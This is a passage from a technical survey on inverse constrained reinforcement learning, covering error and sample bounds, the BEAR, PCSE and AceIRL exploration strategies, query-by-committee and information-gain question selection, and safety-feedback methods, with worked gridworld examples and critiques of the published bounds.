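$$|c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)| \;\le\; \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c(s')\Big| \;+\; \big|A_r(s,a)-\hat A_r(s,a)\big|\,\zeta(s,a) .$$

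The first term comes from errors in the estimated transitions, weighted by V_c, the expected future cost of the states those transitions lead to. The second term comes from errors in estimating what the expert gave up. When V_c is zero, only the second term remains.

Costs are hardest to estimate accurately when a forbidden alternative is only slightly better than the expert's choice. If its advantage is 0.1, ζ must be 10 to give it a cost of 1, and an error of 0.05 in the advantage then becomes an error of 0.5 in the cost. Yue and colleagues limit ζ to C_max, the largest possible cost, divided by the smallest non-zero absolute advantage.

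The error in the advantage has two sources of its own, because the learner estimates both the environment and the expert. Taking the largest error over all states and actions, the bound is

$$\max|A_r-\hat A_r| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_r(s')\Big| \;+\; \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s}\Big|\sum_a\big(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E\big)(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_r(s')\Big| .$$

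Here π^E(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error recurs at every later step, so the factor is larger when the agent gives more weight to future steps.

The second term of this bound omits immediate reward, so the bound can fail when actions in the same state have different rewards. When γ = 0, for example, the term is zero, even though an error in the estimated expert policy would still distort the advantage. Replacing γΣP(s′|s,a)V_r(s′) with the full action value Q_r(s,a) fixes the bound and doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

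*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies a close parallel for unknown rewards, the set of all rewards that would make the expert optimal. The paper proves that if the learner correctly records which actions the expert uses, small errors in the transitions cause only small errors in this set. The learner can therefore estimate the whole set from samples without first choosing one reward to explain the expert's behaviour.

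### How many visits an estimate takes

The learner estimates both quantities by counting:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat\pi^E(a\mid s)=\frac{N^E(s,a)}{N^E(s)} .$$

N(s,a) is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those tries that led to s′. N^E(s) is the number of expert actions the learner has seen in s, and N^E(s,a) is the number of those that were a.

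From these counts, Yue, Wang and colleagues derive a confidence width for the cost of each state-action pair:

$$I(s,a)=\frac{\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ell(s,a)}{2N(s,a)}}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{3}\,\gamma\,C_{\max}\Big(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{\min^{+}|A_r|}+1-\gamma\Big), \qquad \ell(s,a)=\log\frac{12\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,N(s,a)^2}{\delta} .$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, min⁺|A_r| is the smallest non-zero advantage in absolute value, and |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cost in the true set has a cost in the estimated set no farther away than the largest of these widths, and vice versa. Yue, Li and Liu propose two exploration strategies, BEAR and PCSE, that use widths of this kind to decide where the agent should go next.

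As with ACOL's intervals, halving a width takes about four times as many visits, and slightly more once the slow growth of ℓ is included. Suppose the true success rate of the move up in the two-column grid is 10 percentage points above the critical rate of 22 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 185 attempts make a 95 per cent interval narrow enough to exclude the critical rate when the estimate is accurate.

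The full formula is far more pessimistic. Take a grid of 49 cells with four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The width stays above 1, the largest possible cost, until the learner has tried every action in every cell nearly a billion times, so before then the formula can't narrow down any cost. Yet in the four grid worlds that Yue, Wang and colleagues tested, a learner that sampled every cell-action pair equally reached policies with costs close to zero within 25 to 50 rounds. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing places to explore than for predicting how much exploration a task will take.

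Explicit constraints also seem to need more data than a simple penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues compare ICRL with a method that learns a correction to the reward. Their upper bound on the number of samples is higher for ICRL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9, which they attribute to having to estimate the reward advantage. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller.

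The extra samples can be worthwhile when the environment changes, because new rewards can outweigh a penalty but not a ban, as in the earlier example of the shortcut and the detour. In the two-column grid, a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell stopped working after Yue, Wang and colleagues doubled the reward at the goal and made movement in four cells unreliable.

### An expert answer at every state

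To compute the counts N^E, the learner needs expert actions from every state it visits, including states that appear in no demonstration. Metelli and colleagues, like Yue, Wang and colleagues, use a sampling model in which the learner names a state and an action, then receives the next state and an action that the expert would take in the named state. The agent in Yue, Li and Liu has to travel to a state to sample it, but it also receives an expert action there. This kind of exploration therefore includes a query to the expert.

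The answers can narrow the plausible set in ways that experience of the environment alone cannot. In the running example, the demonstration left open whether the expert avoided the 8-step route because of p1 or p2. Suppose p1 comes first, and the learner finds out what the expert would do from there. If the expert would continue across p2, then p2 is permitted and p1 must be forbidden. If it would turn back, p2 is forbidden, but p1 remains uncertain. However, an agent that has to walk to p1 to get this answer may break the rule in doing so.

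A simulated expert can easily provide these answers, and in the experiments of Yue, Wang and colleagues the expert was a policy trained with the true constraint. A person would find it tedious to answer at every visit, and may not know what to do in a state that the rules should have prevented. One answer per state can be enough, however. If the expert is optimal from every state, and either the constraint is hard or the expert is deterministic, then all the actions the expert uses in a state have the same expected reward. Seeing any one of them gives the learner the correct V_r once it knows the transitions. Further visits improve only the transition estimates, which don't require the expert. If the expert makes mistakes, one answer per state is no longer enough, and the theory behind the feasible cost set no longer holds either.

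### What more exploration cannot settle

With unlimited samples, the learner recovers the feasible cost set exactly, but the set may not contain the true constraint. Yue and colleagues state in their conference poster that a policy that earns no more than the expert may or may not violate the constraint. Patch r in the running example therefore stays uncertain even if the agent knows the exact length of the 14-step route.

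In the two-column grid, the agent can also enter the forbidden cell sideways from the right-hand column, halfway along the expert's detour. That route to the goal takes six moves, the same as the expert's, so the sideways move has an advantage of zero. The feasible cost set therefore assigns it no cost, although it leads into the same cell as the forbidden move up. A policy that is optimal under the learned cost could make this move and violate the true constraint without earning more than the expert.

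One remedy is to assume that costs belong to places rather than moves, so that evidence against one way into a place counts against every way in. The expert's behaviour doesn't establish this, and assuming it may also make estimation less stable. Metelli and colleagues demonstrate the instability for rewards, using an example in which one action leads to the first of two places slightly more than half the time. If the expert prefers this action to one that is equally likely to lead to either place, and only places carry reward, the first place must be worth at least as much as the second. But an arbitrarily small error can push the estimated probability below one half, and the learner then concludes that the second place is worth at least as much as the first. They prove this only for rewards, but a cost tied to places would depend on the same kind of comparison.

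## Two exploration strategies with sample bounds, and how they performed

The confidence widths in the last section show which state-action pairs need more visits, but not how an agent can reach them. Many earlier ICRL methods avoided this problem by assuming a generative model, a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state on request. The learner can then sample every pair equally often until all the widths are small. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't do that, because it has to travel to a corridor to find out where it leads.

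Earlier algorithms also didn't choose samples by how informative they would be. According to Yue, Wang and colleagues, most ICRL algorithms adjust the cost to make the demonstrations more likely under a maximum-entropy model of the expert, like Scobee and Sastry's, and then retrain the policy with the new cost. The retrained policy acts to gain reward, with some randomness, so it may rarely visit the states where the learner's estimates are most uncertain.

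### Exploration when the reward is unknown

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi address the travel problem for unknown rewards in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their example, an agent stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. An expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but think it too hard to reach, so the agent must learn what the paths are like before it can interpret the advice.

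Their algorithm, AceIRL, gives every pair a confidence width C for the unknown reward at each time step h, and adds up the widths along the agent's possible futures:

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{(H-h)R_{\max},\; C_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\} .$$

H is the number of steps in an episode, which is one run from the start. E bounds how much a policy based on the inferred reward can lose from a given point in the episode onward. A greedy version of AceIRL always takes the action with the largest E. It follows this policy for a batch of episodes, recalculates the widths, and stops when four times the largest E at the start is no more than the target accuracy.

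The full version predicts how much the next batch will narrow each width. If the agent has tried a pair 10 times and a policy would try it 30 more times, the width should roughly halve. The full version also ignores uncertainty that affects only policies that can no longer be optimal, by fitting a reward to the data so far and keeping only the policies whose value under that reward is close to the best.

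Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

| Environment | Episodes per batch | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL | Uniform sampling with a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
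| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 | 1,980 |

The greedy version did worse than random exploration in three of these four cases. It repeats one policy for the whole batch, even if the first few episodes remove most of the uncertainty that led it to choose that policy. The full version did better than random exploration in all four, though only slightly with large batches. Even with small batches, it needed almost six times as many samples as the learner with a generative model, although the two have the same worst-case bound up to logarithmic factors. In a small gridworld from earlier work, random exploration did as well as either version.

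### BEAR: using the confidence width as a reward

Yue, Li and Liu use Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR) to adapt this approach to constraints. They aim to estimate a feasible cost set that matches the true one, with corresponding costs in the two sets giving expected cumulative costs within ε of each other.

BEAR uses the width from the last section with slightly different constants and caps it at the largest possible cost:

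$$C_k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{2N_k(s,a)}},\; C_{\max}\Big\}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}\,(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here k counts the rounds, and σ, N and ℓ are as in the last section, except that ℓ has 36 in place of 12. Each round has five steps:

1. Calculate C_k for every state-action pair.
2. Replace the task's reward with C_k, so that trying action a in state s pays C_k(s,a), and find the policy that earns the most.
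3. Follow this policy for a set number of episodes. Record where each action leads and what the expert would do in each visited state.
4. Update the transition estimates, the estimated expert policy and the widths.
5. Stop if the largest width divided by 1 − γ is at most ε. Otherwise begin another round.

The division by 1 − γ in step 5 again allows for recurring errors.

Treating widths as rewards makes the agent plan ahead. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent must choose between two paths. The first starts with an action with a width of 0.4 and offers nothing new after that. The second has two actions with widths of 0.1, followed by one with a width of 0.9. The discounted total is 0.4 for the first path and 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.73 = 0.92 for the second, so BEAR takes the second, whereas a rule that considered only the next action would take the first.

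However, κ is the same for every pair, so the widths differ only because the visit counts differ. BEAR's exploration therefore doesn't depend on where the task's reward lies or where the expert gave something up. In the running example, it would explore the 14-step route across r as thoroughly as the 8-step and 10-step routes, although only the two shorter routes can show that the expert avoided something.

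The cap creates a second difficulty. On a grid of 49 cells with eight actions, under the last section's assumptions (γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and δ = 0.1), the uncapped width of a pair falls below 1 only after more than 300 million tries. Until then, every action gets the maximum exploration reward, so BEAR has no basis for choosing one policy over another. A practical version needs smaller constants or no cap. Without the cap, BEAR is essentially a method that gives larger rewards for visiting less-visited places.

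### PCSE: exploring only policies that could be optimal

Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) also seeks out large widths, but Yue, Li and Liu restrict it to policies that might still be optimal. A policy π has to meet two conditions from every starting state. Write b for the constraint's limit, ε_k for the current accuracy, and V̂_c and V̂_r for expected cost and reward under the current estimates. The first condition concerns cost:

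$$\hat V_c^{\pi}(s)-\min_{\pi'}\hat V_c^{\pi'}(s)\;\le\;4\varepsilon_k+b .$$

The policy's estimated cost may exceed the lowest achievable cost by the constraint's limit plus an allowance for estimation error. (The proofs use 2b instead of b, which makes no difference for a hard constraint with b = 0.) The second condition concerns reward:

$$\hat V_r^{\pi}(s)-\hat V_r^{\hat\pi^*}(s)\;\ge\;\rho_k, \qquad \rho_k=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(2\,\|P-\hat P\|_\infty+\|\pi^*-\hat\pi^*\|_\infty\Big) .$$

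Here π* is the best permitted policy and π̂* is the learner's current estimate of it. Yue, Li and Liu intend the condition to exclude policies that clearly earn less than the expert, since these provide no evidence of a constraint. The learner knows neither P nor π*, so in practice it must replace ρ_k with an upper bound.

The reward condition has the wrong sign for this purpose. Suppose the learner has found the best permitted policy but its transition estimates still contain some error. For that policy, the left side is 0 and ρ_k is positive, so the condition excludes it. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, but ρ_k exceeds 10 once the estimated probabilities for any one pair are off by more than 0.056 in total, and then no policy qualifies. Requiring the difference to be at least −ρ_k fixes this, provided ρ_k also allows for the immediate reward missing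 from the bound in the last section. The set of policies then starts broad and narrows as the estimates improve, without losing the best permitted policy.

PCSE finds its exploration policy by optimising over the share of discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward, cost and accumulated width are all weighted sums of these shares, so the search is a linear program. The resulting policy chooses an action in a state with probability equal to that action's share divided by the state's total share.

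In the running example, once PCSE has learned the route lengths, the corrected reward condition drops the 14-step route and keeps the routes of 8, 10 and 12 steps. Dropping the 14-step route loses no information, since walking it wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about r. But two of the three remaining routes cross forbidden ground.

### What the sample bounds mean

The stated bound for BEAR on the number of samples n is

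$$n\;\le\;\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. (If √2 C_max is larger than κ, it takes κ's place.) Twice the accuracy requires four times the samples. Twice as many cells, or twice as many actions, require twice the samples.

The discount factor matters far more, because κ contains 1/(1 − γ)², which makes the bound grow with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that power by a million. If rewards and costs are at most 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1 in both cases, the rest of κ adds 26 per cent, which makes the bound about 1.26 million times larger. For the 49-cell grid with eight actions, δ = 0.1 and a target accuracy of 1, the logarithmic factor raises that multiple to about 1.9 million. Even at γ = 0.9, the proof's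 constants give a bound of about 110 trillion samples for this grid, or more than 2 trillion episodes of 50 steps.

The bound has the same form as the bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, but the proof doesn't show that it holds for an agent that has to travel to each state-action pair. The proof adds up the visits each pair needs, which is correct for a learner that can sample each pair exactly that often. If the agent reaches one cell only once in a thousand episodes, it has to run about a thousand episodes for each visit it needs there, because BEAR's stopping rule requires every width to be small. The formula has no term for these episodes. AceIRL avoids this problem by measuring the possible loss from where the agent starts, so a cell that the agent almost never reaches contributes little. Yue, Li and Liu also give a second stopping condition for BEAR that adds up widths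 along a policy in this way, but their bound uses the first.

PCSE's bound is the smaller of BEAR's bound and

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2\,(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b)^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\min_{s,a}A_c(s,a)^2\;\varepsilon_K^2}\right).$$

K is the last round. A_c(s,a) is the suboptimality gap, the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s instead of the action with the lowest expected cost, under the true feasible cost closest to the estimate. A larger gap makes a forbidden action easier to identify, and doubling the smallest gap cuts this expression to a quarter. With a hard constraint, γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 1 in the second-to-last round, the expression is 36 per cent of BEAR's bound if the smallest gap is 1, but no improvement on that bound if the smallest gap is below 0.6. Large batches also reduce the improvement, because the accuracy in the second-to-last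 round is then much worse than the final accuracy.

As written, though, the minimum covers every action, including the lowest-cost one in each state, whose gap is 0. This makes the expression infinite, so only BEAR's bound remains. The formula makes sense if the minimum is read as the smallest non-zero gap, but the proof would need a further argument to exclude the zeros. A grid has many zero gaps, because no single move from a cell far from forbidden ground makes future cost unavoidable.

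These are upper bounds, and neither the AceIRL paper nor the BEAR and PCSE paper derives a lower bound. An agent might therefore need far fewer samples, and the bounds can't show that PCSE is faster than simpler exploration on any given task.

### Results in four gridworlds and a maze

Yue, Li and Liu compared BEAR and PCSE with random exploration and three other common strategies. The first, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. The second chooses actions to keep behaviour as varied as possible. The third, an upper confidence bound method, takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Their conference poster mentions six other baselines, but the paper compares six strategies in total, including BEAR and PCSE.

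All four gridworlds were 7 × 7 cells with eight directions of movement. The agent started in the lower left corner, and the goal was in the upper right corner, except in the third grid, where it was in the upper left. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and entering a forbidden cell incurred a cost of 1. The chosen move failed in 5 per cent of steps, and the agent then went in a random possible direction. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, and the learner updated its estimates after each one. The measures were the reward and cost of the learned policy and an overlap score for the inferred constraint, on which 1 is a perfect match.

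PCSE learned fastest, but all six strategies eventually reached similar performance. The training curves are averaged over five random seeds and smoothed with a running average, with bands showing one standard error. They support the ranking in these small grids but give little sense of how large PCSE's advantage would be elsewhere. They also can't confirm the theoretical bounds, whose sample counts are far larger than a 49-cell experiment could run.

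In the second and fourth gridworlds, the overlap score settled below 1 because the learner recovered only part of the forbidden area. The forbidden cells it missed, like r in the running example, offered no better route than the expert's, so more exploration would not have changed the result.

The fifth test was Point Maze, where the agent pushes a ball through a 5-by-5-metre maze with a forbidden area of one square metre. The ball's position and speed vary continuously and the observations are noisy, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice and can't count visits directly. The learner instead estimates the count by fitting a model of how often different states occur and multiplying a state's estimated probability by the total number of observations. Yue, Li and Liu present a map of the constraint PCSE inferred, with curves for reward and cost. The sample bounds don't cover this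 test because they assume finitely many states.

### Violations during exploration

Neither strategy keeps the agent out of forbidden cells while it learns. BEAR rewards the agent for visiting the cells it has visited least, which are likely to include forbidden cells that no expert has entered. PCSE's reward condition favours policies that might earn more than the expert, and when the expert is optimal, a policy can earn more only by breaking the constraint.

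PCSE's cost condition limits only estimated cost, so it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. At the start, the allowance for error is so large that every policy passes. With γ = 0.9 and a hard constraint, stepping onto a single forbidden cell of cost 1 breaches the condition only when ε_k has fallen below 0.25, which requires widths below 0.025 if they are about equal everywhere. By then the agent may have entered the cell many times. The condition also has no effect on forbidden cells to which the learner assigns no cost, such as the ones it missed in the second and fourth gridworlds.

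The published cost curves don't measure this risk, because they record the cost of the learned policy, which can be safe even after thousands of violations in training. The methods are therefore suitable for a simulator, or for an environment where a few violations won't damage what the constraint protects. An agent that must not violate the true constraint even while learning needs a certified safe set to explore from.

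### Learning a constraint or correcting the reward

ICRL needs so many samples that a simpler method might be preferable. An ICRL learner normally solves three nested problems to find a cost, a multiplier λ that converts cost into a loss of reward, and the policy that is best under r − λc. Inverse reward correction replaces λc with a single unknown correction to the reward, so only two problems remain. A correction fits if the expert's policy is optimal for the corrected reward. Earlier experiments found that this simplification did not reduce performance, and Yue, Wang and colleagues examined when that result holds.

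They compare the two methods under uniform sampling with a generative model. The confidence width for a reward correction is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(s,a)}{N(s,a)}} ,$$

which has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) fewer than the ICRL width and does not involve the smallest reward advantage. The hundredfold difference in sample needs mentioned earlier, for γ = 0.9, leaves out the constants. With rewards and costs of at most 1 and a smallest advantage of 0.1, the two formulas imply that ICRL needs about 29,000 times as many samples to reach the same width, before logarithmic factors. If the smallest advantage is 1, the factor is about 300. The actual difference is probably much smaller, but the formulas show why it varies between tasks. A cost has to be large enough to mark even a slightly better forbidden option, while a correction only has to stop the option from being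 better.

An explicit cost has the advantage when the agent moves to a different environment. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that a change in the rewards or dynamics can cancel out a correction, as happened to the penalty in the two-column grid. A transferred cost function keeps its guarantee of safety where the critical regions of the two environments overlap, roughly the places where the constraint affects the best choice in both. They also derive how similar the environments must be for the transferred cost to yield a nearly optimal policy. If the agent will always do the same task in the same place, the correction is therefore the better choice, since it needs fewer samples.

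The restriction to overlapping regions matters. In the running example, an agent that takes its learned cost to a new task will still avoid q, even if crossing q has become more rewarding. But the minimal cost function puts no cost on r, which was not critical on the expert's trip. If the 12-step route is blocked, the agent will cross r even if the rules forbid it.

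## Asking an expert where constraint hypotheses disagree

In BEAR and PCSE, the agent finds out what the expert would do in a cell only by going there, even if the cell is forbidden. A label query avoids that risk because the learner can describe patch r and ask the expert whether the rules permit crossing it. A large environment, though, has thousands of patches to ask about. A common way to choose among them, called query by committee, is to ask about patches that are permitted under some of the remaining hypotheses and forbidden under others.

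### The procedure

1. Draw several constraint hypotheses from a posterior. If there is no posterior, train several constraint models on the same data from different random starting points (an ensemble).
2. List candidate questions, such as one for each state the agent might visit.
3. Compare the hypotheses' verdicts on each candidate.
4. Ask the expert about the candidate that divides them most.
5. Delete the hypotheses that the answer contradicts, or lower their probability if the expert may be mistaken. With an ensemble, add the answer to the data and retrain.
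6. Repeat until the disagreement is small enough or the expert's time runs out.

The committee in step 1 should not be too small. If the learner draws five hypotheses at random from the six in the running example, there is a 14 per cent chance that all five agree on p1, so the learner sees no reason to ask about it. With 20 draws, the chance is about 0.03 per cent.

### Measuring disagreement in bits

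If a share v of the hypotheses forbids a state, the vote entropy of that state is

$$H(v) = -v\log_2 v-(1-v)\log_2(1-v).$$

Vote entropy is 0 when the hypotheses agree on whether a state is permitted and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they split evenly. Posterior variance measures how much their predicted costs differ. If forbidden states cost 1 and permitted states cost 0, the variance is v(1 − v), where v is the fraction of hypotheses that forbid the state, and it ranks states in the same order as vote entropy. The rankings can differ when costs take other values. Suppose the limit is 1, half the hypotheses give a state a cost of 2, and the other half give it a cost of 10. The variance is then 16, but every hypothesis forbids the state, so there is no point in asking an expert whether it is permitted.

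Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which can be calculated here from how many hypotheses each answer leaves. Six equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. Either reliable answer about r leaves three hypotheses, with an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the gain is exactly 1 bit. If the answer about p1 is "permitted", which has probability 1/3, two hypotheses remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. If it is "forbidden", four remain, with an entropy of 2 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 1.667 bits, and the gain is 0.918 bits. By symmetry, p2 has the same gain as p1. Asking about q gains nothing because all six hypotheses forbid it.

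These gains equal the vote entropies, as they always do when the expert is certain to answer correctly. In that case, the learner can score a question by counting votes. Otherwise, it may have to repeat its inference for every possible answer to every candidate question, which Brown and colleagues consider impractical for a robot that must choose questions in real time.

In the earlier task with a 6-step route across p1 and a 10-step detour, r ranked first by information gain, but only an answer about p1 was useful to the agent. The learner can also measure how much an answer would reveal about the best permitted plan. The table compares this measure with information gain about the constraint and with decision value for an agent that is not allowed to risk a violation.

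| Question about | Bits about the constraint | Bits about the best plan | Average steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p1 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1⅓ |
| p2 | 0.918 | 0.251 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can keep asking until one hypothesis remains, it needs 2⅔ questions on average whether r or p1 comes first. No sequence of yes-or-no questions has a lower average with six equally likely hypotheses.

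### Noisy labels

Suppose the expert gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The learner then can't be sure what the expert will say about q, and the entropy of that answer is 0.47 bits. Yet the hypotheses still agree about q, so the answer can't help to choose between them. The general formula for information gain separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_h p(h)\,H(\text{answer}\mid h).$$

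The second term is the uncertainty about the expert's answer that would remain even if the learner knew which hypothesis h was true. For q, the formula gives 0.47 − 0.47 = 0, and for r it gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the expert answers at random about a badly lit corner, there is a full bit of uncertainty about the answer but no information gain. A learner that considers only the first term could keep asking about that corner indefinitely.

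The same distinction applies to an ensemble whose members output probabilities. If every member gives a state a 50 per cent chance of being forbidden, the members agree that the label is unpredictable. The average is also 50 per cent if half the members output 0 and half output 100 per cent, but in that case a label would show which half is right.

A score for choosing queries can be useful even if it mixes the learner's uncertainty with randomness in the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) requests the expert's action where the predicted action has the highest entropy, which includes any such randomness. In tests on randomly generated decision problems, averaged over 200 runs, this rule and the other active rules led to faster learning than random queries did.

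### Drawing the hypotheses from a posterior

To follow this procedure without an ensemble, the learner needs a posterior over constraints that it can update after each answer. Papadimitriou and colleagues' Bayesian ICRL (BICRL) provides one. It accepts disconnected state-action pairs, so a learner could ask what the expert would do in one chosen state and add the answer to the data without needing a whole demonstration. BICRL also allows for random transitions.

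The main obstacle is computation, since the expert may have to wait for the update before the next question. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) notes that most earlier constraint-inference methods have to optimise a new policy at every iteration. Papadimitriou's thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways to reduce this work. Hierarchical BICRL infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines them. The other method learns from ranked groups of demonstrations without computing a new policy at each iteration.

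BICRL also works with discrete states. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes it as an active constraint learning method that, unlike the paper's own, cannot infer high-dimensional constraints in continuous spaces. For unknown rewards, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces slow posterior sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by gradient steps. The method can learn from raw pixels, and the paper tests active learning on random gridworlds and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A constraint version would need the same kind of approximation to handle large environments. However, variational approximations are often too narrow, so hypotheses drawn from them agree more than the evidence justifies.

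### Halving the set of hypotheses

If the expert's answers are reliable, a question that splits equally likely hypotheses evenly rules out half of them. Twenty-five such questions are enough to find the true forbidden set among the 33.5 million possible in Chou and colleagues' 5 × 5 grid before any demonstration. But asking whether each cell is forbidden also takes 25 questions, in any order, so choosing questions carefully does not reduce the number needed.

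Choosing questions carefully helps when an answer about one cell provides evidence about others. If the learner knows that the forbidden region is a single rectangle of cells, only 225 hypotheses are possible, and eight questions would be enough if each split the set almost evenly. No first question about a single cell splits the set that evenly. The best one is about the centre cell, which 81 of the rectangles contain and 144 don't.

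Generalized binary search always asks the question that comes closest to an even split. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it from yes-or-no answers to an expert's choice among several actions. Each hypothesis is a possible reward function. Let h(x,a) be 1 if action a is optimal in state x under hypothesis h, and −1 if it is not. With p(h) as the probability of h, the algorithm asks about the state with the smallest value of

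$$W(p,x)=\max_a\sum_h p(h)\,h(x,a).$$

W is 1 when all hypotheses recommend the same action, and it falls as their recommendations become more divided. The method also works for other classification problems. With "permitted" and "forbidden" in place of actions, W is 0 for r, 1/3 for p1 and p2, and 1 for q, which is the same ranking as before.

After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every hypothesis that predicted it by γ̂ and the probability of the others by a smaller number β̂, then rescales. The learner sets β̂ above the expert's true error rate, so that a mistaken answer does less damage. If the true hypothesis is in the set and the set meets a structural condition, the probability of ending with the wrong one after t answers is at most

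$$|\mathcal H|\,(1-\lambda)^t .$$

Here |ℋ| is the number of hypotheses, and λ depends on the error rates and on how well the available questions split the set of hypotheses. If each question has two possible answers, the questions split the set well, and the learner allows for errors 10 per cent of the time although the expert never errs, then λ is 0.22. To be 95 per cent sure of the result, the learner then needs 22 answers for six hypotheses and 92 for 33.5 million. The number of answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but 22 is many more than the running example needs when answers are reliable.

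Sometimes no available question splits the hypotheses nearly evenly. If 100 equally likely hypotheses each forbid a different single cell, a question about one cell provides only 0.08 bits, and the learner may need 99 of them. Asking whether a path through 50 of the cells is permitted would split the set in half, and seven questions of this kind would find the forbidden cell. The search may therefore be slow because of the kind of question the learner can ask.

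Melo and Lopes also handle a case where uneven splits mean the learner has nearly finished. Suppose a corridor is forbidden from some metre mark onwards, and the learner gives probability 0.8 to mark 6, 0.1 to earlier marks and 0.1 to later ones. Hypotheses with a total probability of 0.9 permit mark 5, and hypotheses with the same total forbid mark 6. Asking about either mark therefore splits the hypotheses unevenly, but only the leading hypothesis gives different verdicts at the two marks. The algorithm asks about one of them at random, and an answer of "forbidden" at mark 5 or "permitted" at mark 6 would count against that hypothesis.

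The structural condition requires a chain of such neighbours between any two states, with only one hypothesis changing its recommendation at each link. A set that contains every possible policy fails this condition. Melo and Lopes note that no answer then carries over to other states, so the learner has to sample every state sufficiently and active learning offers almost no improvement. The same is true of the 5 × 5 grid when every combination of forbidden cells is possible.

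### Asking about unfamiliar trajectories instead

Training a committee of large neural networks takes a lot of computation because each member is trained separately. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, avoid this by asking an evaluator about trajectories that contain unfamiliar states. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the agent is given the reward and the limit on cumulative cost but has to learn which states are unsafe. The agent runs its current policy and the evaluator labels some of the resulting trajectories, so the evaluator sees violations only after the agent has committed them. The learner then updates its cost model, followed by the policy.

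RLSF cuts each trajectory into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The model could estimate the probability that a segment is safe by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, but over a long segment the product becomes so small that training is unstable. With a 99 per cent chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps, the product is about 0.004 per cent. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment. The best estimate of the probability that a state is safe is then the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments.

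If the evaluator makes no mistakes, this scheme labels every unsafe state correctly, but it mislabels safe states that share a segment with an unsafe one. RLSF therefore wrongly forbids a safe state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If the feedback covers every state, any policy that is safe under the ideal learned cost is also safe under the true cost.

To choose trajectories, RLSF converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts how often each code has appeared in the feedback. It treats a state as novel if its count is zero, and shows the evaluator every trajectory with at least a set number of novel states. (The printed pseudocode reverses this test.) The number of queries falls as the agent's surroundings become familiar. Melo and Lopes would call this strategy mellow because it makes every query that might be informative,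 whereas an aggressive strategy such as generalized binary search looks for the most informative one.

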